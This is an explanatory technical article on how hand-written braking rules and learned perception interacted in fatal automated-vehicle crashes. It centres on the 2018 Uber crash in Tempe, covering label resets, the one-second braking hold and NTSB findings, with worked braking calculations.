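# Hand-written action rules and learned perception in fatal automated-vehicle crashes

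## How an automated car decides to brake

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The software has to work out what surrounds the car and decide what the car does next. For the first task, developers usually train models on large collections of labelled examples. For the second, engineers have traditionally written explicit rules that set when the car may brake, how hard, how long it waits for confirmation and which detections it ignores. Trained perception is sometimes late or wrong, so a rule that seems sensible can receive input its author never planned for. Official investigations of a few fatal crashes recorded what happened when this occurred. The main ones concern an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and two Ford cars that struck stopped vehicles at highway speed in early 2024 while running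 BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system.

### Driver assistance and full automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system fails. On a motorway, such a car can hold its lane behind a lorry, but the driver is responsible for avoiding a ladder in the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated all three crashes, classifies BlueCruise as Level 2, even in hands-free mode, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

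An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, as in a robotaxi that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Uber's system in Tempe was also one. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes software that changed lanes, overtook slower vehicles, turned and stopped at traffic lights, all on routes that Uber had mapped beforehand. Because the system was still in development, Uber put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene.

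Partial automation builds on simpler functions that many ordinary cars also have. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed that the driver sets and a gap to the vehicle ahead. A car set to 65 mph that comes up behind a van doing 55 slows to 55 until the van leaves the lane. Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to a hazard, for instance with a chime when traffic ahead stops. If the driver does not respond, automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes. BlueCruise combines ACC with lane centring. AEB runs separately, and drivers of the Ford model in the 2024 crashes could switch it off and keep using BlueCruise.

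All of these functions can raise false alarms or miss hazards. A car might brake hard for an overpass because the radar echo resembled a stopped vehicle, which drivers often call phantom braking, or it might fail to slow for a broken-down vehicle. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring more certainty before the system acts, but the system will then miss more real hazards or react to them later. How much certainty they require depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the Ford cars, radar alone could trigger FCW for a moving object, while AEB needed high confidence from radar and camera data combined. NTSB investigators point out that false alarms are a greater concern for AEB, because needless emergency braking puts the traffic behind at risk, while a needless chime is a nuisance.

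### One cyclist, from sensor to brake

The processing chain in Uber's cars ran from the sensors through perception, prediction and planning to the controls. Matt Ranney, who worked on simulation at Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, drew it that way in *Inside a Self-Driving Uber* (Ranney, 2018) for a London conference twelve days before the Tempe crash. Suppose one of these cars is travelling at 45 mph, about 20 metres per second, behind a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second in the same lane.

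A lidar unit on the roof measures the distance to objects somewhat more than 100 metres away or closer by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar does the same with radio waves and reaches 180 metres in a narrow beam. Cameras cover all sides, and the forward one also reads traffic lights. At 20 metres per second the car covers 180 metres in nine seconds and 100 metres in five, so every later step has to fit into that time. The sensors output only distances, echoes and pixels, from which later steps must identify objects such as a cyclist.

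Perception turns this output into a list of objects. Detection establishes that something of a certain size is at a certain spot. Classification gives it a label, and Uber's software had four: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for unknown objects. The software determined the label through sensor fusion, combining the lidar, radar and camera readings into one estimate.

Tracking matches an object in one scan to the same object in the next. A single scan from most lidars gives an object's position but not its speed. If a scan half a second later shows a cyclist 2.5 metres farther along the road, the software can calculate a speed of 5 metres per second and a heading. The stored positions make up the object's tracking history.

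Path prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next several seconds. Uber's software generated several possible trajectories from the tracking history and an assigned goal, which was where an object with that label was presumably heading. A bicycle in a travel lane, for example, could be assigned the goal of continuing along that lane with the traffic. The choice of trajectory changes the calculated time to a collision. If the cyclist is 60 metres ahead and the software predicts that they will keep riding, the gap closes at 15 metres per second and the car has four seconds. If it predicts a stationary object, the gap closes at 20 metres per second and the car has three seconds. If it predicts that the cyclist will be in the neighbouring lane, the two paths never meet and the prediction gives no reason to brake.

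The planner compares the predicted trajectories with the car's own intended path, which begins as the mapped route. Where they intersect, it changes the motion plan, usually by slowing gently or moving over. Ranney said the plan covered about ten seconds and changed constantly. Uber had separate emergency rules for sudden hazards, when a gentle change would come too late. The controls then convert the plan into commands to the brakes, accelerator and steering.

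Engineers specify a brake command by its deceleration, in metres per second squared or as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). A driver who slows evenly from 30 mph to a stop in four and a half seconds decelerates at about 3 metres per second squared, or 0.3 g. NTSB investigators treat 1 g as typically achievable for a car like the Fords on a dry, level road. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes. If the driver presses the pedal gradually and takes 1.5 seconds to reach 0.3 g, the jerk is 2 metres per second cubed, but if the driver stamps on the pedal and reaches 0.3 g in 0.3 seconds, it is 10. Capping jerk makes the ride smoother, but the brakes take longer to reach full force.

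### Which steps engineers train and which they write

In the San Francisco version of the talk, which the software site InfoQ published in June 2018, Ranney called Uber's perception "mostly learned models". Uber trained its detectors on recordings from San Francisco streets in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Prediction mixed learned models with hand-coded algorithms. Planning enforced traffic laws, speed limits and turn restrictions. It seems to have been hand-written, although Ranney did not explicitly call it that, because somebody has to encode a turn restriction and Uber had people check that its maps encoded the traffic laws correctly.

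Ranney describes how Uber's engineers repaired a trained component. On a narrow street in Pittsburgh, a safety driver had to take over because the car was passing too close to someone getting out of a vehicle. The software had detected the person but not the open door. The engineers labelled more data, retrained the model and replayed the original sensor logs through it, and the new path left enough room. They could not find and correct the mistake directly, as they could with a written rule. A written rule is also easier for an investigator to reconstruct after a crash, because the company can state it in a sentence.

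This division of labour was typical of its time, but some newer designs do not use it. In an end-to-end system, one learned model maps sensor input to a planned path or directly to the controls.

### The investigators and the regulator

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates aviation, railway, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It establishes the facts, determines a probable cause and issues safety recommendations. It does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. The probable cause need not concern the software. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a personal phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. In its findings, it also said that the braking design increased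 the risk of testing on public roads.

The NTSB relies on the companies it investigates. According to its *The Party System*, a company can become a "party" to an investigation and send technical staff, but not lawyers. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy and may propose findings, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the findings of the group that examined the automation in the Tempe crash. Its members were one NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior technical adviser from Volvo, which had built the car. Uber supplied a summary of the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor information, from which they built their timeline.

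Volvo's own modules also recorded the car's motion, and the NTSB found their record consistent with that data. The object labels and predicted paths had no second record to check against, because the Volvo systems that might have detected the pedestrian were off. In the Ford crashes, part of the explanation for why AEB did not react also came from the company, whose representatives met with investigators. Company engineers know their own systems best, so asking them is a reasonable way to learn how a rule works, but their account of why they wrote it deserves somewhat more caution.

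The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets and enforces the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can seek a recall when it finds a safety defect, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board can only make recommendations. When the Tempe report came out in late 2019, NHTSA had no standard for forward collision warning, automatic emergency braking (AEB) or automated driving systems. In May 2024 it issued a standard for AEB on new light vehicles, most of which must comply by September 2029.

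### Gaps in the record

NTSB investigators describe the decision rules in enough detail for a reader to redo the calculations. The NTSB's automation report on Tempe gives the deceleration and jerk at which Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency, and the steps that followed, but it doesn't identify which parts of perception Uber had trained. The report on the Ford crashes likewise covers sensor fusion and the confidence that automatic emergency braking required, but includes little about the models that produced that confidence.

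The distinction between learned and hand-written parts is therefore partly an inference. Ranney's talk is the best evidence for Uber, but it is a general account that does not specify the software version in the crash car. The behaviour recorded in Tempe is consistent with the talk. The label for one woman pushing a bicycle changed repeatedly within a few seconds, as a trained classifier's output might when an object matches none of its categories well, although a hand-written classifier's output could also change this way. There is stronger evidence for how the software responded to each new label, because Uber explained those rules and the log shows them operating.

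Few crashes are documented even this well. Federal law, as published by govinfo, directs the NTSB to investigate the highway accidents that "the Board selects", and it selects few. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* lists about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, compared with about 60 in rail, highway, marine and pipeline transport combined. Some highway cases end in a brief, which the NTSB's *Highway Accident* describes as a short narrative, a probable cause and any recommendations. A brief rarely contains enough detail to reconstruct a braking rule.

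The cars also differ greatly in what they store. Uber's engineers used their logs for development, so the test vehicle recorded the whole trip. No federal rule required the Fords to record how their partial automation behaved. In the second Ford crash, in Philadelphia, the BlueCruise module kept two seconds of data from before the impact, and only about the vehicle directly ahead, although the system tracked many objects. It logged a request for a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds but not whether the warning reached the driver. The Ford in the first crash, in San Antonio, recorded less. A manufacturer may not learn of a crash promptly. The NTSB found that Ford's wireless data programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and sent data only with the owner's consent.

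## Losing an object's history when its label changes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90, an SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and automated driving system. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. It was heading north in the right-hand lane at 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting.

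Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left towards the kerb on its right, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. To reach the car's lane, she had to cross roughly 20 feet of road where two left-turn lanes begin, then the 13.6-foot-wide left through lane. The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, but only for a planned right turn at the next junction. The operator was looking down until about a second before impact, and Volvo's own emergency braking was off.

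Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. But for the next four seconds, the software did not predict that she would be in the car's lane.

### The labels and predictions before the crash

Two months after the crash, Fortune (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary account, in which Herzberg's label went from unknown object to vehicle to bicycle. The data that NTSB investigators later published show a less orderly sequence. The table lists each change of label or predicted path, and each entry holds until the next one. The software seems to have updated its predictions about ten times a second, judging by the intervals between entries.

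| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | First detection, with an estimate of speed |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stays where it is | New object for the lidar, so no history and no speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is | New label, so no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | Same label, so history is available again; vehicles follow their lane |
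| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying put and the left through lane | No history after each change; lane-following when the label stays the same |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is | New label, so no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Same label, so history is available again; bicycles follow their lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane | New label, and unknown objects have no goal |
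| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | New label and no history, but a goal of following the lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on her right. She was walking to the right, so the plan could only work if she stood still. The plan remained valid for two more updates. At 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path, the car could no longer steer around her, and the software registered an emergency. A separate rule then delayed braking for one second.

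The NTSB's road measurements allow an estimate of what the software could have predicted from her movement alone. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact, and the middle of the car's lane is about 40 feet from that kerb. She therefore covered 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 metres per second, which is a brisk walk. At a steady pace she would have entered the left through lane 3.8 seconds before impact and the car's lane 1.2 seconds before impact, reasonably close to the recorded times of 3.9 and 1.5 seconds. A straight line through her positions between 5.2 and 3.9 seconds would therefore have ended in front of the car, while the car was still 243 feet (74 metres) away.

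### Four rules that shaped the predictions

Uber's software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever perception changed the object's label. The NTSB found that the system tracked Herzberg until the crash, but after each of these reclassification resets, it predicted her path as if she had just appeared. With only one position to go on, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. The resets happened 4.2 seconds before the crash, several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, and again at 2.6 seconds.

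The NTSB's descriptions of the reset do not include Uber's reason for it. Uber may have discarded the history because a change of label can mean that the tracker has treated two objects as one. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, for example, the van's past positions don't help predict the pedestrian's path. In Tempe, though, the object was the same after the label changed, so its old positions were still useful for predicting its path.

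Objects labelled "other" had their own rule. The software assigned them no goal, treated their current position as permanent and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The NTSB's explanation is that an unknown object's general direction of travel would also be unknown. That is reasonable about the object's goal, but sensors can measure its current motion even when the software can't identify it. This rule, rather than the reset, applied for most of the second between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact. The label did not change in that time, and the lidar took about ten readings of something moving sideways at walking pace.

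The system assigned goals to vehicles and bicycles, and in a travel lane the goal was normally to follow that lane. At 3.9 seconds, Herzberg had just entered the left through lane and was labeled a vehicle, so the system predicted that she would travel along the lane, parallel to the car. It made the same prediction at 2.5 seconds, when she was labeled a bicycle. Both times, the label had stayed the same long enough for her tracking history to be available again, but the prediction was still wrong.

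The short history could explain the path predicted at 3.9 seconds before impact, when the label was only 0.3 seconds old and the pedestrian had moved about half a metre in that time. It explains the later period much less well. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 until 1.5 seconds, about eleven updates, and the predicted path did not change even though she walked more than a metre and a half towards the car's lane. Most likely, the lane-following goal outweighed the observed movement, although the NTSB notes that path prediction relied on numerous factors beyond those in its table. Removing the reset alone might not have prevented the crash.

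The NTSB says in its automation report that the software assigns a newly relabelled bicycle in a travel lane the goal of following the lane. The software did this at 1.2 seconds, but at 2.6 seconds it predicted that a newly relabelled bicycle would stay still. The report's description of the rule is evidently a simplification.

Under the last of the four rules, the software assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk, so it did not start by assuming that the person might cross the road.

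### The claim that the software could not predict jaywalkers

The press focused mostly on the rule about pedestrians. Insurance Journal ran the headline *Uber's Self-Driving Car That Killed Pedestrian Lacked Tech to Detect Jaywalkers* (2019), and Smart Cities Dive reported that the car did not stop because Uber had not programmed it to react to jaywalkers, people who cross outside a crosswalk. Both articles drew on the NTSB's documents. Fortune (2019) quoted the key statement that the system design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

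The claim is too strong. Elsewhere in the same documents, the NTSB explains that the software could predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed velocity if it continually detected the person and classified them as a pedestrian. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Smart Cities Dive lists "pedestrian" among the labels she received, but that label does not appear in the NTSB's data.

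Brad Templeton (2019), in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, corrected his earlier coverage, arguing that the missing crossing goal played no role in the crash because the software only used pedestrian goals for objects it had labelled as pedestrians. In his view, the real technical error was that the software discarded an object's history each time it changed the label. He writes that classification errors "happen all the time" and that developers are supposed to compensate by having the software track an object's movement even when it can't identify the object exactly.

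NTSB investigators list the missing goal among the reasons for the failed prediction, along with the wrong labels and the discarded history. Templeton has the better case for the sequence that the car recorded. The missing goal would have mattered in a slightly different crash, for instance if the label had alternated between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". Each reset would then have removed the observed velocity, and the software would have had no crossing goal to use instead.

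### How much road an unstable label can cost

A simple model shows roughly how much delay a reset can add. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Uber's software. Suppose the label in each new frame matches the previous one with probability q, independently of earlier frames, and the software needs k matches in a row before it has a usable history. Any mismatch resets the count to zero.

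Let E(k) be the expected number of frames until k matches in a row. To get there, the software first needs k − 1 matches in a row and then one more frame. With probability q that frame is a match and the wait is over, and with probability 1 − q everything starts again. So

E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − q)E(k), which gives E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1)/q.

Starting from E(0) = 0, this adds up to

E(k) = 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qᵏ = (1 − qᵏ)/((1 − q)qᵏ).

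For k = 3 and q = 0.9, the expected wait is about 3.7 frames. At ten frames a second and 45 mph, the car travels about 7.5 metres in that time. With q = 0.5, the wait is 14 frames, or 28 metres. A system that kept the history through label changes would need three frames, or 6 metres, in either case.

Three frames may also be too few, because a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves only 16 centimetres between frames, which measurement noise could easily hide. If the software needs ten matches in a row (a full second of history), the expected wait is about 19 frames (38 metres) at q = 0.9 and about 115 frames (231 metres) at q = 0.7. The second distance is longer than the range of Uber's radar, so on average the car would reach the person before it had a usable history.

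Real labels do not change independently from frame to frame. In Tempe the label twice held steady for about a second and alternated rapidly in between. Long steady periods make the delay shorter than the formula's estimate, and bursts of changes make it longer. The model also applies only if the software uses the history well once it has it, which Uber's software apparently did not do between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds.

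### What Uber changed, and what its simulation can prove

By the time Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, it had changed its software to predict an object's path using all of the object's previous positions, even after its label changed, along with the goals associated with the current label. The software could now also assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

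NTSB investigators asked Uber how the technical changes would have affected the crash. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software and reported the results. The new version detected Herzberg and correctly classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, which would have prevented the crash.

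The simulation is good evidence that the new software as a whole would have handled the situation, though Uber was testing its own product. It does not show how much the reset contributed. The new perception software labelled Herzberg correctly, so the simulation did not necessarily test what happens when a label keeps changing. Better perception might have been enough on its own, because the old rules could already predict a midblock crossing for someone with a stable pedestrian label. The new crossing goal might also have been enough once the label was right. The September version included other changes too, according to the NTSB's automation report.

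To isolate the effect of the reset, Uber would have had to run the old prediction software on the original sequence of labels with only the reset removed. If the software had still predicted travel along the left lane, the lane-following goal would have been the more serious problem. The NTSB's account of the simulation does not mention such a run.

### Avoiding an object without knowing what it is

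Several safety engineers raised more basic objections to the design when details of the investigation came out in November 2019. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, posted to a system safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin (2019) pointed out that with repeated resets the system could have no rule that, whatever an object is, "it is moving so as we're going to hit it". He thought a decent hazard identification process, in which engineers list in advance the ways a design could cause harm, would have caught the problem.

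Kevin Driscoll (2019) of Honeywell asked in the same discussion why developers cared so much about classification. He thought only two classes mattered: objects that are a collision hazard and objects that a car can safely hit, such as windblown snow or plastic bags. Peter Bishop (2019) of the safety consultancy Adelard sketched a design along these lines. It would use infrared sensors and radar to find objects, extrapolate each one's position from its current motion, and react if a collision was possible. Bishop's design would also ignore static objects off the planned path, much as Uber's did, but it would measure whether an object was static, while Uber's software inferred this from the label "other".

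Hugues Bonnin, posting as Ug Free (2019), replied that classification is necessary to predict an object's next move. He has a point, because a straight-line extrapolation cannot anticipate that a child standing at the kerb may run out, and it will predict a collision with every pedestrian who walks briskly up to the kerb and then stops. Driscoll's scheme also needs some classification, and Driscoll doubted that automated vehicles would soon be able to tell a thick streak of blowing snow from a hard-packed drift.

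Labels help with tracking as well as with prediction. According to *CANMOT* (2026), small objects such as pedestrians return fewer lidar points than large ones, so their measured positions are less certain, and compact objects give less reliable headings than long vehicles. A tracker can use the label to decide how much weight to give each measurement, but that is no reason to discard an object's past positions when its label changes.

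The critics seem right about the last few seconds before a collision. In Tempe, the labels led the system to a wrong forecast even though the measured motion was simple and pointed to the correct one. A system can use labels to refine its forecast and still brake for any solid object whose measured path crosses its own.

Tracking without labels is an old idea. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) describes early work in which researchers grouped lidar points into objects, tracked the objects, and only then classified them as car, cyclist, pedestrian or other. *Data collection from highways* (2026) notes that the step that links detections across frames works the same way wherever the detections come from. The paper's vehicle counter finds moving shapes by comparing the video with the background, which doesn't require identifying them.

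Finding unfamiliar objects reliably in the first place is harder. After the crash, Wong, Wang and colleagues at Uber's self-driving division worked on this problem. Their paper *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a network trained to place lidar points from the same object close together in an abstract space, whatever the object is. The system first matches points to known classes, then clusters the remainder into unknown objects. It was scored from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines how many objects it finds with how accurately it outlines them. On a large set of recordings from North American cities, it scored 66.0 for unknown objects, compared with 62.7 for the best of the other methods tested. It scored 81.5 for known objects such as vehicles and pedestrians. The score for unknown objects was lower mostly because the system was worse at finding them;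 it outlined those it found nearly as accurately as known objects. More recent work, such as *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025), uses the network's uncertainty to pick out unknown objects.

Another approach is to keep the classifier and stabilise its output. *NextStop* (2025) describes a lidar tracker that keeps each object's history and gives it the most common label among its detections, because the network's labels were sometimes inconsistent over time. This avoids the reset, but it might not have helped in Tempe. At ten frames a second, the lidar labelled Herzberg "other" about ten times before it first labelled her a vehicle. If the alternating period was split about evenly, "other" would have remained the most common label until the emergency. Under Uber's rules, the system would then have kept predicting that she was standing still.

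Keeping history also has drawbacks, so a tracker needs a limit on how long it keeps an object that the detector has stopped reporting. *Albireo* (2026), which concerns object detection in video, keeps a confirmed object for a short time after the detector misses it. Extending this to five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the screen after the objects had moved or gone. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle, with a tracker that drops an object only after nine missed detections in a row. In that scenario, another five misses lead to a crash.

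Discarding information about an object too early can be just as dangerous. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports a simulated collision involving Apollo, an open-source driving system. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned around them, then failed to detect them for a few frames and made a new plan that left them out. It detected the pedestrian again too late to stop. Uber's reset had a similar effect on the prediction, even though the car's sensors were still detecting Herzberg.

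### Checking labels over time

A label that changes several times in a second is a sign that something is wrong, and software can detect the changes without knowing the correct label. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020), which cites the Tempe crash, proposes short functions that examine a model's inputs and outputs and flag likely errors. One function could check whether an object in a video rapidly changes its class, and another whether lidar and camera detections agree. The tested functions needed at most 60 lines of code, and between 88 and 100 per cent of the cases they flagged were real errors. The model had made many of these errors with high confidence, so a check based on its own uncertainty would have missed them.

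Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, also start from the Tempe crash. They developed a formal language in which engineers can state what they expect of perception over time. One example requires a newly detected object to receive a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. In a short sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detector broke this requirement by relabelling a cyclist as a pedestrian within three frames. If the requirement is too strict, engineers can instead require a correct label in four out of every five frames.

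The strict version gives an early warning when applied to the Tempe data. Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so her label should have been final by 4.6 seconds, but it changed from "other" to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds. Counting from the first lidar detection instead, the first clear violation comes at about 3.8 seconds, more than two seconds before the software registered an emergency.

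The tool that Hekmatnejad and colleagues released works on recordings, so it could not have caught the problem while the car was driving, but engineers might have used it to find the problem before the crash. Uber's test fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing midblock. The logs probably included other cases where a person's label changed as they crossed, and a search for unstable labels could have found them.

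The usual ways of scoring perception do not encourage such a search. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard measures do not capture how stable detections are over time. The index it proposes covers the stability of an object's confidence score, position, size and heading, but not its label. According to *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023), common evaluation methods also ignore how serious different misclassifications are. In Uber's software, whether Herzberg was labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" had little effect on her predicted movement, while when she was labelled "other", the software did not expect her to move at all.

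A stable label can also be wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic sign recognition, measures how often a system changes its label for the same sign, and warns that a system that is always wrong in the same way gets a perfect consistency score. The label "bicycle" did not change during the second leading up to the 1.5-second mark, so a check for label changes would have found nothing wrong in that period.

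Such checks also depend on perception reporting the object. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, includes rules that flag objects which keep appearing and disappearing, but these rules have nothing to compare if perception never detects the object. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to detect these misses from the internal activity of a lidar detector. Their monitor uses several consecutive frames to estimate whether the detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead. Using several frames instead of one raised its score from 0.686 to 0.704, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When set to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a missed object, it also raised an alarm in 76 per cent of the frames without one. A car that braked for every alarm would be undrivable, so the monitor can at most serve as a weak signal alongside others.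 The unstable labels in Tempe were a far easier problem, because every change was in the software's output.

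## The one-second hold on emergency braking

Uber's software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. From then on, the car's behaviour depended on Uber's written emergency rules. These limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, made the software wait one second before acting, and ruled out hard braking that could not prevent the collision. Removing only the one-second wait, the best-known of these rules, would have changed little.

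### The decision procedure

The NTSB's automation report and its final report describe the procedure in much the same way:

1. When an object's predicted path crosses the car's own, the software works out how much braking would prevent a collision. If a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed are enough, it adjusts the motion plan and brakes.
2. If preventing the collision would take more than either limit, the situation is an emergency and action suppression begins. For one second, the software holds back the planned braking while it verifies the hazard and calculates another path. The operator can take over during this time but gets no alert.
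3. If the hazard turns out to be false or resolves itself within that second, the car drives on.
4. If the hazard remains and the car can still avoid it within the two limits, the software brakes as hard as they allow.
5. If the car can no longer avoid it within the limits, the software sounds an alert and slows the car gradually. It does no mitigation braking, meaning that it does not brake hard just to reduce the impact speed.

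Uber told investigators that it added the hold because false alarms could have caused "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". The main safeguard in an emergency was the operator, who was supposed to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent. The operator had to judge this without knowing that the software had detected an emergency. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* (2019) says that the software alerted the operator when the hold began, but according to the NTSB's final report, the software gave no alert then.

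Taken literally, the fourth step could hardly ever apply to a stationary obstacle. An emergency begins when the limits are already too low to prevent the collision, and a second later the car is closer and needs to brake even harder. The software could brake fully after the hold only if the situation had eased, for example because a vehicle ahead had stopped braking and pulled away.

This creates a sharp threshold. At 45 mph, a car that keeps to both limits needs about 42 metres to stop. If the software first predicts a collision with a stationary object 45 metres ahead, the car stops in time. If it first predicts the collision at 40 metres, it waits one second while the car travels 20 metres. Stopping in the remaining 20 metres would take about 10 metres per second squared, slightly more than 1 g, so the car only slows gradually and hits the object at close to its original speed. If it had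 started braking at 40 metres, within the same limits, it would have hit the object at about 13 mph. The NTSB's description may leave out conditions that made this threshold less sharp, but the Tempe data match the procedure as written.

### From the swerve plan to the impact

The car was about 28 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43.8 mph when the software planned to steer around her, 1.5 seconds before impact. The NTSB's timeline records the plan but no steering, and the software dropped the plan 0.3 seconds later, when it next changed its label for her.

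The car travelled about 6 metres in those three tenths of a second. If the software had started to brake 1.5 seconds before impact, as hard as its limits allowed, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph. To stop short of her within those limits, it would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. If the software had predicted her path correctly at 2.5 seconds, the car could have stopped without using the emergency rules.

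When action suppression began, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph. It kept slowing gently for its planned turn, and when the hold ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 40.5 mph with about 3.6 metres left. Stopping in that distance would have required nearly 5 g, which no road car can achieve. The software therefore sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. In *Death By Uber 1*, the human factors specialist Marc Green says this left the operator an impossibly short time to take over. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the automated driving system, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

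Because of a slight communication delay, the data do not show whether the planned slowdown started before the operator took over. The recorded speeds suggest it may have. The car lost 2.7 mph during the one-second hold, then another 1.5 mph in less than a fifth of a second, about three times the earlier rate. However, small errors in the recorded times would change that ratio considerably, and the car was also slowing for the turn.

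### What immediate braking would have achieved

The recorded speeds allow an estimate of what would have happened if the car had braked as soon as the software registered the emergency. The initial speed v₀ was 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The car covered about 18.7 metres during the hold and 3.6 metres afterwards, so the distance d to the impact was about 22.3 metres. The estimates assume that Herzberg kept to the same path, the operator did nothing, and the car was not already slowing at the start.

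If the deceleration a is constant from the first moment, the speed at impact follows from

v² = v₀² − 2ad.

With a = 7, this gives 7.8 metres per second, or between 17 and 18 mph. To stop in 22.3 metres, the car would have needed about 8.4 metres per second squared (0.85 g). That was above Uber's limit but below the 0.92 g that Tempe police found the car could average on that road.

With a jerk limit j, the deceleration has to build up from zero. After t seconds it is jt, so the speed and the distance travelled are

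v = v₀ − jt²/2 and x = v₀t − jt³/6.

With j = 5, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared. The car would have covered the 22.3 metres in 1.24 seconds, before the brakes reached that maximum, and would have slowed by less than 4 metres per second. With j = 20, the limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the brakes reach the maximum in 0.35 seconds and stay there for the rest of the distance.

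| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact | Energy compared with the actual impact |
|---|---|---|
| Actual crash (gentle slowing) | 39 mph | 100% |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph | 79% |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph | 36% |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 to 18 mph | 20% |
| 0.92 g at once | Stops about 1.6 metres short | 0% |

The second row depends most on the assumption that the car was not already slowing. It was in fact slowing at roughly 1 metre per second squared when the emergency began. If braking had built up from that rate, the impact speed would have been about 31 mph instead of 35 under the old jerk limit, and about 22 mph instead of 23 under the later one.

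The last row is a physical limit that a real car would have struggled to reach. It leaves only 1.6 metres to spare, so the brakes would have had to reach full force within about a sixth of a second to stop the car in time. When the software registered the emergency, it was almost certainly too late to stop before reaching Herzberg, but the car could still have braked enough to hit her at a much lower speed.

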